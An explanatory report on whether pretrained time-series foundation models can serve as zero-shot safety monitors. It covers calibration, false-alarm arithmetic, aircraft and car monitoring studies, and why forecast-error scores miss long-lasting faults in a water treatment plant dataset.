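# General-purpose foundation models as safety monitors for systems they were not trained on

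## What a safety monitor does and what a pretrained model brings to it

A safety monitor is a component that watches a running system and raises an alarm when the system is unsafe or about to become so. A smoke detector is a simple example. Others are software that tracks the vibration of an aircraft engine and a program that checks an AI agent's actions and halts the agent before it wipes a database. Engineers have mostly built monitors one system at a time, using recordings of that system. Large pretrained models now offer a shortcut, because engineers can use a model that someone else trained on a large amount of other data to monitor a system that was not in that data.

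### The parts of a monitor

A pump in a waterworks might have sensors that report its pressure, temperature and vibration once a minute. A safety monitor observes these readings and computes an anomaly score, a number that should be higher when the readings are more suspicious. The operator chooses a threshold in advance, usually with the help of recordings from normal running, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score passes it. The alarm then has to lead to some action, such as turning on a panel light or automatically shutting down the pump.

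The same arrangement works when the monitored system is a machine-learning model. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 studies of such cases. The monitor captures the model's inputs and predictions and computes metrics from them. Some organisations rely mostly on engineers who inspect the system from time to time, while others have software detect problems and raise alerts without human involvement.

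In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) recommend deciding before a system goes into service what to do immediately after an alert, how to assess its impact and how to fix its cause. This planning matters because the harm from a mistaken alert depends on the response. A false alarm that only turns on a panel light briefly distracts an operator, but one that triggers a shutdown may leave a town without water.

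A monitor can make two kinds of mistakes. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe moments at which it raises an alarm, and the miss rate is the share of dangerous moments or events at which it raises none. Moving the threshold lowers one rate but raises the other, so lowering both requires a score that better separates danger from safety.

### Why a new site is hard

What counts as normal differs from machine to machine. Vibration that is routine for an old pump may mean a failing bearing in a new one, and a monitor tuned to the wrong normal will sound its alarm constantly or never. So developers usually record the system for weeks or months, then fit a model to the data. Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026), which announced a family of forecasting models, gives the standard account of how such models learn. Classical methods usually learn from the history of one series of measurements.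 Neural networks can learn from many related series, but developers typically train them from scratch on each dataset, and what they learn does not carry over to new domains.

A new site has very little local data, meaning recordings from the system the monitor will watch, and almost no recorded accidents. Local data will build up over time, but accidents may remain scarce because a well-run plant can go years without a serious failure, and nobody will cause one, such as a burst water main, just to record it. Hodge and colleagues note that some data are too expensive or too dangerous to collect. Naveed and colleagues point out that correct answers are often unavailable while the system is running, so engineers cannot count its errors and watch for changes in the data as a proxy.

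Safety engineers have a further reason to work system by system. Their argument that a system is safe covers only stated conditions, called its operational design domain. In an example from Hodge and colleagues, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain of a car developed for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the car's model may not have learned it from a handful of training images. A monitor should catch both situations, but the designers have few examples of either.

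### What a foundation model is

A foundation model is pretrained on broad data and meant for many tasks rather than built for one. The large language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. Zero-shot use means applying such a model to a new system without training it on that system's data.

Many monitors read measurements, and the relevant foundation models for these are time-series models, which take in a stretch of measurements and forecast the next ones. Chen and Wang (2026) observe in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* that such models, like older statistical ones, estimate how probable each possible future is given the past. A classical model estimates its coefficients from the series at hand, whereas a foundation model's parameters are already fixed by training on a large and varied collection of other series, and it adapts to the new series only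 by taking its recent values as input.

Google's TimesFM-3 (Jain and Sen, 2026), for example, cuts each series into patches of 32 time steps and turns each patch into a token, the unit that a transformer network processes. Some layers relate each patch to earlier patches of the same series. Others relate it to the other series at the same moment, so a pump's temperature can inform the forecast of its pressure. For each future step, the model predicts nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The reading at that step should fall below the predicted 90th percentile nine times in ten.

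Many recent models learn to produce quantiles by training on the pinball loss. For a quantile level τ, a forecast q and a true value y, the penalty is τ(y − q) if y is above q and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below. At τ = 0.9, a forecast that is too low is penalized nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, and the average penalty is smallest when the forecast is the value that 90% of outcomes fall below.

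A zero-shot model still needs data from the site. Before it answers, it reads a stretch of recent data called the context window, whose length is limited. Amazon's *Chronos-2* accepts at most 8,192 steps, so for a pump with one reading a minute, it can't use anything more than six days old. *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) tests the effect of this kind of limit. Several models forecast a household's electricity use, minute by minute, through a scheduled power cut, when the record held just one earlier cut. The released versions did worse when the earlier cut fell outside their context windows. One model with extra training on very long histories forecast the new cut almost exactly, using an earlier one from 3.8 years before. This matters for a monitor because the one past event that resembles the coming failure will often be old.

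### Three ways to turn such a model into a monitor

A foundation model that forecasts pump pressure does not yet raise alarms. Somebody has to derive an anomaly score from it.

The most direct method is to compare the forecast with what then happens. Suppose the model predicts that the next pressure reading will be between 3.8 and 4.2 bar, and the gauge shows 5.1. The reading is 0.9 bar above the predicted range, which is 0.4 bar wide, so the score can be 0.9 divided by 0.4, or 2.25. Dividing by the width makes an error count for less when the model predicted a wide range.

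Another method uses embeddings instead of forecasts. An embedding is the list of numbers a pretrained model uses to represent an input internally, and similar inputs tend to have similar lists. A monitor for a car might store the embeddings of a few hundred ordinary road scenes and score each new camera image by its distance from the nearest one. An image of a road covered in foam should be far from all of them. This method needs no further training, but someone must supply scenes that are ordinary for this particular car.

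The remaining option is to ask a model that handles both images and text for a judgement in words, for example by showing it the view from a ship's bridge and asking whether anything ahead calls for a change of course. The answer can identify the hazard, which a distance cannot do. But the model now writes the score itself, and two nearly identical images may get different answers.

A single monitor can combine all of these. Mistral describes a hypothetical plant in which a forecasting model flags an anomaly on a pump, a software agent compares the embedding of the signals with those of past failures, and other agents read the maintenance records and draft a diagnosis.

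Forecast errors and embedding distances both measure how unexpected the data are, rather than how dangerous the system's condition is. A planned shutdown will produce large forecast errors unless the model is given the schedule, which several current models accept as an extra input. A pump that runs every night at a pressure its pipes cannot bear for long will score as normal on both measures if last week's data are used for comparison. A model that gives its judgement in words could in principle do better in both cases, because its training data may have included text about shutdowns and pipes, but whether it does so in practice has to be tested.

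### When stated confidence is right, and when it stops being right

A prediction interval is a range that a model predicts will contain the next value with a stated probability, such as 90%. Coverage is how often the true value falls inside the interval. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that its 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time, and likewise at other levels. Calibration also applies to predictions expressed in words. Of the scenes to which a well-calibrated model assigns a 70% chance of a hazard, about 70% should contain one.

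A well-calibrated forecast can still make a poor alarm. TimesFM-3's nine quantiles run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so the widest interval they directly give is an 80% interval. Even with perfect calibration, one reading in five will fall outside that interval. A monitor that raised an alarm each time would do so 288 times a day on a healthy pump read once a minute. Serious hazards lie much further out in the tails, which the nine quantiles do not directly describe.

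A model can also have good coverage overall but poor coverage when it matters. An operating regime is a recognisable condition of the system with its own typical behaviour, such as free-flowing or congested traffic, or a pump running at steady speed or starting up. If a pump spends 90% of its time at steady speed, with coverage of 95%, and 10% starting up, with coverage of 45%, the average coverage is 90%. An auditor who looked only at the average would pass this model, even though its intervals miss the true value more than half the time during start-up, which may well be when pipes break.

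A foundation model's confidence depends partly on its training data, which the technical report *Timestral* (2026) treats as a prior, a set of assumptions about which processes are plausible. A model trained on series with too much unpredictable variation makes wide forecasts even for a regular series, and one trained on series with too little is overconfident. Data unrelated to pumps therefore affect the width of the interval around the waterworks pump. Timestral's pretraining used only artificial series, and real ones were added only at a later stage.

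This is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built or tuned on and the data it receives in use. A common example, which Hodge and colleagues also give, is a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The images look different, but what counts as a pedestrian has not changed. Naveed and colleagues distinguish this from concept drift, in which the relation between input and answer changes. For example, after an overhaul, the same vibration may no longer indicate a worn bearing. A change of regime need not be a shift if the model was built or tuned on data from both regimes. A monitor built from local data may face a shift eventually, but a foundation model at a new site is likely to face one from the start, and an operator who does not have the pretraining data cannot measure it directly.

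### The arithmetic of rare hazards

Suppose a monitor judges the pump's data in short windows, each counted as one case, and 1 window in 10,000 is dangerous. The monitor catches 95% of the dangerous windows and raises false alarms on 1% of the safe ones.

In 10,000 windows there will be, on average, 0.95 correct alarms and almost exactly 100 false ones (1% of 9,999), so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is real. With one-minute windows, the monitor would sound between fourteen and fifteen alarms a day, but a real danger would occur only about once a week. A technician would probably have stopped running to the pump by the second month. For even half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to roughly 1 in 10,500.

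The example also shows why the choice of metric matters. AUROC is the probability that a dangerous case gets a higher anomaly score than a safe one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The monitor just described has an AUROC of at least 0.94, which would look excellent in a results table. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that were right) and recall (the share of dangers caught). With precision of 0.0094 and recall of 0.95, the monitor's F1 is only about 0.02. Precision depends heavily on how rare danger is, while AUROC does not depend on it at all. AUPRC summarises precision across all levels of recall, so it is more informative when dangerous cases are rare. Its chance level is the share of dangerous cases, which is 0.0001 in this example.

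### The models at the end of 2026

Google released TimesFM-3, the newest TimesFM, on 31 August 2026. It has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion time points. *Google releases TimesFM-3* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that Google limits the public weights to non-commercial and non-production use, which would rule out using them in a working plant. Amazon's Chronos-2, from 2025, has 120 million parameters and drew about 37 million downloads in one month of 2026. *Chronos-3* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reported in December that its successor, Chronos-3, comes in five sizes with open weights and can use written notices about coming events. *Introducing t0-beta* (The Forecasting Company, 2026) compares the company's own model with other leading ones, including IBM's Granite-PatchTST-FM, Datadog's Toto 2.0 and NXAI's TiRex-2. Mistral's Timestral came out in October and the ci-proto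 family in November.

Four models took first place on fev-bench, a public set of 100 forecasting tasks, between the end of August and early December: TimesFM-3, Timestral, ci-proto XL and Chronos-3. But fev-bench and its two main rivals, GIFT-Eval and TIME, score forecasts and do not count alarms or misses. A model's pretraining data may also include some of the test series. *t0* (2026) notes that TIME was assembled from data outside the public training collections to try to avoid this.

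### The open question

A forecasting model can rank first on every benchmark without having been tested as a safety monitor. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026) examines where such models fail in zero-shot use and urges practitioners in high-stakes industries to be cautious. It found that similar overall scores hid Chronos-2's failure to use the additional input series it was given.

Testing the monitor on site takes a long time when hazards are rare. To support, with 95% confidence, a claim that the miss rate is below 5%, a monitor must catch 59 independent dangerous events without a miss. If one minute in 10,000 is dangerous, that takes more than a year of recording, during which the pump must be in danger 59 times. Most operators would want an answer sooner and for less money. The evidence therefore has to come largely from other sites, from the model's behaviour on safe data, or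 from a small amount of well-chosen local data. Operators need to know what must be true before they can rely on such a model where it has never been tested.

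## Monitors trained for one aircraft and one car

The obvious alternative to a pretrained monitor is one trained on plenty of data from the system it watches. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) presents such monitors for a simulated aircraft that steers itself along a runway and a simulated car that keeps itself in its lane. In each vehicle, a neural network interprets camera images and a controller uses the network's output to steer. Such networks often come from outside suppliers, so the team building the vehicle may have no access to their weights or training data. The monitors therefore require no access to the network beyond its outputs.

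### From a distance to an alarm

The method starts from a measurable safety requirement, such as keeping the aircraft within 5 metres of the runway's centreline. If d is the actual distance from the centreline, known from GPS, the safety metric is y = |d| − 5. An aircraft 3 metres off the line has a metric of −2. A metric of zero or more is a violation.

At each time step, a forecasting model receives the recent values of this metric, the recent outputs of the neural network, and a fixed description of the conditions, such as the time of day and the cloud cover. It predicts quantiles of the metric for each of the next few seconds. The monitor takes the highest value of one chosen quantile over those seconds and raises an alarm if that value is zero or more.

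This score is a forecast of the danger itself rather than a forecast error, so an odd but harmless manoeuvre should not trigger a warning. But the monitor can warn only of hazards for which someone has defined a metric.

Sharifi and colleagues take the quantile from the dangerous tail, usually the 99.5th percentile, so that the monitor stays silent only when a violation is unlikely. If the forecast is well calibrated and this percentile stays below zero, the chance of a violation is at most 0.5% at any one second and at most 1.5% over three seconds. A monitor that used the median could stay silent while the chance at each second was close to one half. One that used the average forecast could also stay silent while a sizeable share of the possible futures lay above the limit.

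### The two tests

For the aircraft, Sharifi and colleagues ran 1,996 taxiing scenarios in X-Plane 11, a flight simulator also used to train pilots. Each run lasted about 200 seconds, for a total of about 111 hours. They added a second requirement that the aircraft's heading stay within 5 degrees of the centreline. For the car, they reused an existing set of 31 simulated laps in clear weather, fog, rain and snow. The laps were cut into 175 short episodes totalling about 51 minutes, less than 1% of the duration of the aircraft data.

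They compared four forecasting models. DeepAR predicts one second ahead, then uses that prediction to predict the next second. Seq2Seq, MQCNN and the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) predict all the coming seconds at once. They trained each model on the earlier part of every run, tested it on the last 20%, and repeated this 30 times. The main horizon was three seconds, which they took as the minimum time a person needs to take over. On the aircraft they also tried twelve seconds, with histories one, three or nine times as long as the horizon. The experiments took more than 7,500 GPU hours.

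TFT made the best alarms at three seconds. Its average results were:

| Requirement | Quantile used | Recall | Precision | Missed violations | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, distance | Median | 0.985 | 0.993 | 729 | 348 |
| Aircraft, distance | 99.5th percentile | 1.000 | 0.924 | 17 | 4,026 |
| Aircraft, heading | Median | 0.618 | 0.804 | 867 | 345 |
| Aircraft, heading | 99.5th percentile | 0.932 | 0.308 | 154 | 4,809 |
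| Car, distance | Median | 0.627 | 0.880 | 56 | 13 |
| Car, distance | 99.5th percentile | 0.985 | 0.605 | 2 | 97 |

The tail reduced the miss rate for heading from 38% to 7%, as intended, but more than two-thirds of the alarms were then false.

The near-perfect distance result is limited evidence that the monitor can predict violations before they begin. The counts imply about 49,000 test windows with a distance violation across roughly 1,040 runs, or nearly 50 per run. Sharifi and colleagues explain that the aircraft's network often mistook a line more than 5 metres to one side for the centreline and kept following it. In those runs the aircraft was already in violation, and a forecast that simply repeated the latest reading would have caught most of the windows. Heading violations came to about five per run, so they are probably a better test of prediction.

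None of the four models was a plain "no change" forecast, so the size of this effect is unknown. The same problem arises in medicine, where *Towards actionable hypotension prediction* (2025) relays the concern that well-known predictors of low blood pressure score well largely because of the current reading. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) did make this comparison for a test-flight monitor, and the monitor's forecast was more accurate than using the current value.

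Violations were also far more common in the aircraft test than they should be on a real runway. If they were a thousand times rarer and the safe windows stayed the same, the distance monitor would raise about 49 correct alarms and 4,026 false ones, so its precision would be about 1%. Precision on a real runway might be higher, because an aircraft that tracks the line properly spends less time near the limit, where false alarms are most likely.

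### Why TFT won

DeepAR cannot take the neural network's outputs as input, and its errors build up as it feeds its own predictions back in. These limitations explain why it did worse than TFT at three seconds, but not why MQCNN and Seq2Seq, which have neither limitation, also did worse. Sharifi and colleagues did not isolate why TFT outperformed those two. They suggest that its advantage in raw forecast accuracy shrank on the car because TFT is a transformer, and transformers tend to need more data.

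DeepAR gave better alarms than TFT on the aircraft at a twelve-second horizon, but it was slow. TFT took about 2 milliseconds at every horizon, while DeepAR took 10 milliseconds with a moderate history and much longer with a long one. The Indy Autonomous Challenge, a race for driverless cars, allows a control cycle of at most 10 milliseconds. These timings come from a data-centre GPU, not the smaller hardware in a vehicle.

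They also found that forecast error tracked recall fairly well but precision hardly at all, which matters for anyone choosing a pretrained model from a forecasting leaderboard. On the distance requirement, DeepAR had the second-lowest forecast error at the 99.5th percentile, well below that of MQCNN and Seq2Seq, but it raised nearly 20,000 false alarms, against about 2,200 for MQCNN and 1,600 for Seq2Seq.

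### What a new site would have to supply

To repeat this for another system, a team needs a metric it can measure while the system runs, and a simulator or archive that can supply many violations of different kinds. Sharifi and colleagues call the violations crucial. Just over half of the aircraft runs had a distance violation in their test portion, partly because a network repeatedly lost the centreline.

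Better systems fail less often, even in simulation. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2025) cites two tools for provoking failures in self-driving software. One found 19 violations in 360 minutes, and the other found 50 in 1,000 simulations. The flight-test monitor needed less, but each of its training sets still included 50 unsafe runs.

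It is also unclear how well a trained monitor would work outside the setting it was trained in. The test windows came from the same runs as the training data, so the aircraft monitor was not tested on another runway or aircraft. Its performance varied even on the runway and aircraft it was trained for, and was worst on cloudy afternoons.

A partial remedy is to update the monitor while the system is running. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) describes a monitor that compares its recent safety forecasts with the actual outcomes and adjusts its error margin accordingly. It can measure each error only after the forecast period has passed, and it still needs a model that can predict the system's next states.

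### An attempt with no training data

Mao, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Safety Prediction for Autonomous Robots with Foundation World Models*, tried to avoid using any recordings. A world model learns to simulate a system by predicting what the system's camera will see after each action. It normally has to be trained on that system, as does a separate classifier that judges whether a predicted image is safe.

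Mao and colleagues replaced the trained components with pretrained ones. Segment Anything, a vision model that outlines the objects in an image, finds the moving objects, and a program reduces each to the coordinates of its centre. A language model, either GPT-3.5 or Gemma 7B, receives the recent coordinates and actions as text and predicts the next coordinates. The program then moves the objects in the image to those coordinates so that the controller can choose its next action, and the cycle repeats. Because coordinates have a physical meaning, checking safety takes only a calculation. A person still has to define the safe range and may have to decide which objects matter.

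The tests used two standard simulated problems. In one, a cart balances a pole and counts as safe while the pole leans less than 45 degrees. In the other, a lunar lander must stay above its landing zone. The trained monitors used for comparison had learned from 30,000 additional sequences.

Mao and colleagues describe the zero-shot results as comparable to supervised learning, and on the cart the F1 scores mostly support this. But their scoring treats "safe" as the positive class, so F1 measures how well a model recognises safety, and the false-positive rate is the share of dangerous cases it misses by calling them safe. At the longest horizon, 30 steps, the language-model versions missed between 77% and 100% of the dangerous cases. With two past observations and the pole upright, Gemma missed every dangerous case but had an F1 of 0.987. A program that always answered "safe" would get the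 same F1 if 97.5% of the cases were safe. Given eight past observations, the supervised models missed between 8% and 17% of the dangerous cases.

The lander results have the opposite problem, too many false alarms. With eight observations, GPT-3.5 missed fewer than 1% of the dangerous cases at every horizon. At 50 steps it missed none, so its precision on safe cases was 1, but its F1 was 0.326. That implies a recall of about 0.19, meaning it raised false alarms on about 81% of the safe cases.

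The trained models compared with GPT-3.5 scored an F1 of exactly zero on the lander in all 24 settings. Yet one of them, a multilayer perceptron (a basic kind of neural network), had predicted the lander's horizontal position more accurately than GPT-3.5 at every prediction horizon when given up to four observations. Mao and colleagues attribute the zeros to overly smooth predicted paths, but such a uniform result could also come from a fault in the test. Outscoring models that all scored zero is weak evidence for GPT-3.5's ability as a monitor.

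GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B are old models, and a current one might do much better. Neither was designed for this task. Mao and colleagues mention Chronos, then a new foundation model built for forecasting, but did not try it.

### The missing comparison

The obvious next experiment is to replace TFT with a zero-shot time-series foundation model and keep the same metric and alarm rule. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that does this for an aircraft or a vehicle. *Explore the Use of Time Series Foundation Model for Car-Following Behavior Analysis* (2025) comes close. It uses zero-shot Chronos as a baseline for forecasting how one car follows another, but it does not use the forecasts to raise alarms.

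The closest match is *Cross-Sample Augmented Test-Time Adaptation for Personalized Intraoperative Hypotension Prediction* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), which used an earlier version of TimesFM to forecast surgical patients' blood pressure 5, 10 and 15 minutes ahead. The danger limit was a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. With readings every two seconds, zero-shot TimesFM had a recall of 65% and a precision of 61%. Fine-tuning on about 1,500 other patients raised precision to 65% and left recall unchanged. With readings every 30 seconds, fine-tuning raised recall from 59% to 63% and lowered precision by one percentage point.

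Tuning on local data therefore improved TimesFM only slightly. UniTS, another pretrained model in the same study, gained between 11 and 15 points of F1 from the same tuning, so the result may not extend to other models. A monitor that misses a third of the dangerous cases is weak, whether or not it has been tuned. Li and colleagues did not include a small model trained from scratch. Separately, *Towards actionable hypotension prediction* reports that a trained TFT has forecast blood pressure during surgery, but that does not show which model would do better on the same patients.

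Evidence from related problems gives some reason to expect the trained model to do better. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Time-Series Foundation Models and Multimodal Dietary Context for CGM Forecasting*, found that zero-shot models did not consistently beat small trained ones at predicting blood glucose, though the study measured forecast error, not alarms. Light fine-tuning improved the forecasts considerably, and by about as much for people whose data was not used in training. Wen and Chen (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, also found that small local models beat a pretrained one on engines and pumps.

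*TS-Fault* (2026) compared 21 forecasters on clean data and on data with structural faults. Its results are more worrying for a monitor, which has to work when faults occur. TimesFM's mean squared error was the second lowest on clean data, at 0.516, but averaged 163 under faults. The three foundation models, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, had the three highest errors under faults. A suggested cause is that these models rely on familiar rhythms and smooth change, and cannot recover when a fault breaks the pattern.

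The experiment would be easy to run because Sharifi and colleagues have published their aircraft data, but it would need some care. Their main test gave each model only nine readings, one per second. TimesFM-3 processes its input in patches of 32 steps, so a fair trial would let it read the whole run so far. TimesFM-3's quantiles also stop at the 90th percentile. If that percentile stayed below the limit for three seconds, the chance of a violation could still be as high as 30%, compared with 1.5% for the 99.5th percentile, so someone would have to extrapolate to higher percentiles and check that the results are accurate. Heading would be a better test than distance, the other aircraft requirement, because a model could do well on distance by predicting no change.

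## Long-lasting faults in a water treatment plant

An experiment similar to the one missing for aircraft and cars exists for a water treatment plant. In *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Uray, Messineo and colleagues (2026) applied TimesFM to the plant's readings without training it on them, and turned its forecasts into alarms. They used the forecast error as the anomaly score, rather than a forecast of a safety metric. Engineers then don't have to define each hazard in advance, but the method works only if a faulty plant is harder to predict than a healthy one. The plant was harder to predict when a fault began, but not while the fault lasted.

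### The plant and its faults

The data come from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working plant in Singapore that filters about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes the recording. The plant ran day and night for eleven days in December 2015 and logged 51 channels (sensors, valves and pumps) once a second. It ran normally for seven days, and during the other four the researchers attacked it, often by sending false sensor values to its controllers. The paper lists 36 attacks, while the dataset's official page, iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, lists 41.

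The attacks lasted from a few minutes to an hour. In one, a level sensor showed a nearly full tank for seven minutes, so the controller pumped water out and the true level fell below the low mark. Given enough time, this would have emptied the tank and damaged the pumps. A sensor stuck at a high value without an attack could do the same harm, so SWaT also serves as a test for ordinary faults.

### How a fault disappears from the score

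TimesFM version 1.2.0, which Uray and colleagues used, forecasts one series at a time. They therefore ran it separately on each of the 51 channels, after rescaling every channel to a mean of zero and a variance of one. For each channel the model read the last 100 values and forecast the next 32. The anomaly score at time t is the sum of the errors across all channels:

e(t) = Σ |forecast of channel c at t − reading of channel c at t|

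During normal running the score stays low, apart from brief spikes when a signal switches sharply. When a fault begins, the context window still holds only normal readings, so the model forecasts more of the same and the error jumps. Faulty readings then gradually replace the normal ones in the window. Once the window holds only faulty readings, the model correctly forecasts that the faulty behaviour will continue, and the score falls back to nearly zero. When the fault ends, the window is still full of faulty readings, so the model forecasts more of them and the score jumps again.

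At one reading a second, 100 readings cover less than two minutes, so even an attack of a few minutes would outlast the window.

An invented example with one channel makes the timing clearer. Suppose the level in a tank is normally 50 cm. A fault raises the reading to 60 cm for 600 steps, then the reading returns to 50 cm. The forecast is the average of the last 100 readings, a crude stand-in for TimesFM. The last column shows the score from a monitor that always compares the reading with the normal level.

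| Steps since the fault began | Reading (cm) | Forecast (cm) | Forecast error (cm) | Distance from fixed normal (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 60 | 55 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| 599 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| 600 (fault over) | 50 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| 650 | 50 | 55 | 5 | 0 |
| 700 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 4 cm, the forecasting monitor sounds an alarm for the first 60 steps of the fault but not for the other 540, so an operator who came on shift in the middle of the fault would see no alarm. It then sounds a false alarm for 60 steps after the tank has recovered. Its recall is 10%, its precision 50% and its F1 about 0.17.

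The problem is probably worse with a real forecaster than with an average. After a handful of steady readings at 60 cm, a good model would forecast 60 cm, and the alarm would stop sooner. Uray and colleagues similarly argue from their results that TimesFM fails because it follows the plant's behaviour so well, whether that behaviour is normal or not.

Slow faults are even harder to detect. If the same 10 cm rise took 1,000 steps, the average of the last 100 readings would lag the true level by only about half a centimetre, so the score would never come near the threshold, even at the start.

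Uray and colleagues suggest using the model to find change points instead, the moments when a system switches from one behaviour to another. A monitor could keep its alarm on from the first spike until a person cleared it. But their paper gives no score for this use, and its plots show spikes when a signal changes sharply in normal operation. A plant that starts and stops pumps all day might produce many of these, and the operator can't tell from a spike's size whether a fault has begun, a fault has ended or a pump has switched on.

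### Monitors with a fixed idea of normal

The last column of the example stays at 10 cm throughout the fault because the monitor's definition of normal does not change. The baselines in Uray and colleagues' comparison work the same way. Uray and colleagues took the figures for these baselines from *Position* (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a critique of the field which found that very simple methods matched or beat elaborate neural networks.

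PCA error was the best of these methods on SWaT. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the main patterns in how the 51 channels vary together during normal operation, and Sarfraz and colleagues kept the first 30. The method reconstructs each new set of readings from those patterns, and the error is the part it cannot reconstruct. If a tank's reported level does not match the flow into it, the error should stay large for as long as the mismatch lasts. The L2 norm, an even simpler score, is the square root of the sum of the squared readings after scaling. It does not account for time or relations between channels.

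Uray and colleagues also tried TimesFM without its forecasts. They joined the model's internal representations of each channel's last 100 readings into one long embedding, then trained an isolation forest on embeddings from the normal days. An isolation forest splits the data at random and gives a high anomaly score to points that take only a few splits to separate from the rest. This version doesn't require training TimesFM, but it does require local data to train the isolation forest.

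| Method | F1 by time step | F1 by interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.217 |
| Any sensor outside its normal range | 0.231 | 0.230 |
| TimesFM embeddings and isolation forest | 0.480 | not reported |
| L2 norm | 0.782 | 0.366 |
| Distance to the nearest normal reading | 0.782 | 0.372 |
| PCA error | 0.833 | 0.574 |

The embeddings did far better than chance but far worse than the norm. The forest's definition of normal is fixed, but each embedding describes only a short stretch of readings, so a tank holding steady at the wrong level may look much like one holding steady at the right level. This is more likely because such models commonly remove a window's level and scale before processing it. A plot from Uray and colleagues shows normal and abnormal embeddings partly overlapping, though the data come from WaDi, a related water distribution dataset, rather than SWaT.

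The embeddings may even have lost information. *Towards Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Lan, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.546 for an isolation forest on SWaT without a foundation model. The gap of 0.066 is only suggestive, because the two studies may have prepared the data differently.

The table has no row for the forecasting version. Uray and colleagues write that its F1 was close to zero, with the threshold chosen to maximise F1 on the test data. That cannot be right, because flagging every reading would score higher. About 12.2% of the test readings are abnormal, so a threshold low enough to flag them all gives a recall of 1, a precision of 0.122 and an F1 of 2 × 0.122 / 1.122, or about 0.22. The best threshold can't do worse than that. The random scores in the table reach 0.218 for the same reason. Lan and colleagues give a more credible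 figure. They ran TimesFM on SWaT as a comparison for their own model and got 0.228, which is hardly better than flagging every reading.

So the evidence for absorption is the shape of the error over time, which Uray and colleagues show for an excerpt of the data. They do not count how many of the attacks showed this pattern.

The baselines would also probably perform worse in a real plant than the table suggests. Sarfraz and colleagues chose the thresholds using the test data, as most of the field does, but a real operator has no labelled faults to tune on. SWaT also has a small number of long faults, so a method can get most of its F1 score by detecting a few of them. The right-hand column corrects for this by weighting each interval equally regardless of length, and the L2 norm's score falls from 0.782 to 0.366. Sarfraz and colleagues advise researchers to stop using SWaT as a benchmark,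 calling it flawed and unreliable.

Local training does not guarantee a clean signal either. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) plots the scores of several locally trained detectors on SWaT. All the scores stayed high during a long anomaly, as expected from the argument about fixed models. But M2N2's score took thousands of steps to settle after the anomaly ended, and the detectors trained without labelled faults missed another anomaly.

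### Whether the problem is wider than one old model

Uray and colleagues tested TimesFM 1.2.0, which is several versions behind TimesFM-3, on one dataset with one short window. Current models accept much longer histories. At one reading a second, the 8,192 steps that Chronos-2 accepts would cover more than two hours, so an hour-long fault could not fill the window. A longer window may not solve the problem, because a forecaster learns to rely on whatever predicts best, and in the middle of a steady fault that is the most recent readings. Newer models can also relate channels to one another, which might help them detect a level that is inconsistent with a flow, but they could equally learn the faulty relation from the window.

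Other work suggests that the weakness extends beyond this version and this plant. In *When Foundation Models Are One-Liners*, Zhu, Carpentier and Verbeke (2026) tested five families of time-series foundation models, including TimesFM and Chronos, at several sizes and window lengths. As anomaly detectors, none differed significantly from moving-window variance or squared difference, two scores that each take one line of code. They conclude that anomalies are not consistently harder to forecast or reconstruct than normal data. In *Complexity- and Statistics-Guided Anomaly Detection in Time Series Foundation Models*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues describe a similar effect in models that reconstruct their input instead of forecasting it. They often find it in data dominated by slow variation, and many tank levels vary in this way.

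The closest replication is *On the Application of Time-Series Foundation Models for Detecting Long-Context Anomalies*, from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. It tested two foundation models on three industrial control systems, and both struggled with long-lasting anomalies. Attacks on control systems often cause such anomalies, so this is a serious weakness in a safety monitor.

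Some studies report better results, mostly with embeddings. *THEMIS* (2025) combines Chronos embeddings with standard outlier detection and reports competitive performance on SWaT. Uray and colleagues mention another system that does well with Chronos embeddings, and say they cannot tell whether the model, the benchmark or the outlier detector explains the difference. Forecasts can also work well for some faults. In *Are Time Series Foundation Models Ready for Oil and Gas Drilling*, Chronos-2 detected abnormal loads and torques on a drill with a higher F1 than small neural networks, by a margin that varied with the task. These results don't contradict the account of absorption, which concerns forecast errors during faults that outlast the window.

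### Keeping the fault out of the window

If the trouble starts when faulty readings enter the context window, one remedy is to keep them out. The workshop study proposes a method called Forecast Fallback, which replaces suspicious readings with the model's own earlier forecasts. In the tank example, the window would still contain readings of 50 cm, the model would keep forecasting 50 cm, and the error would stay at 10 cm until the fault ended.

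Forecast Fallback raised AUROC by 0.1 to 0.45. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, the model with the largest gain must have started at 0.55 or below, which is close to guessing. The improvement is still large for a change that involves no retraining.

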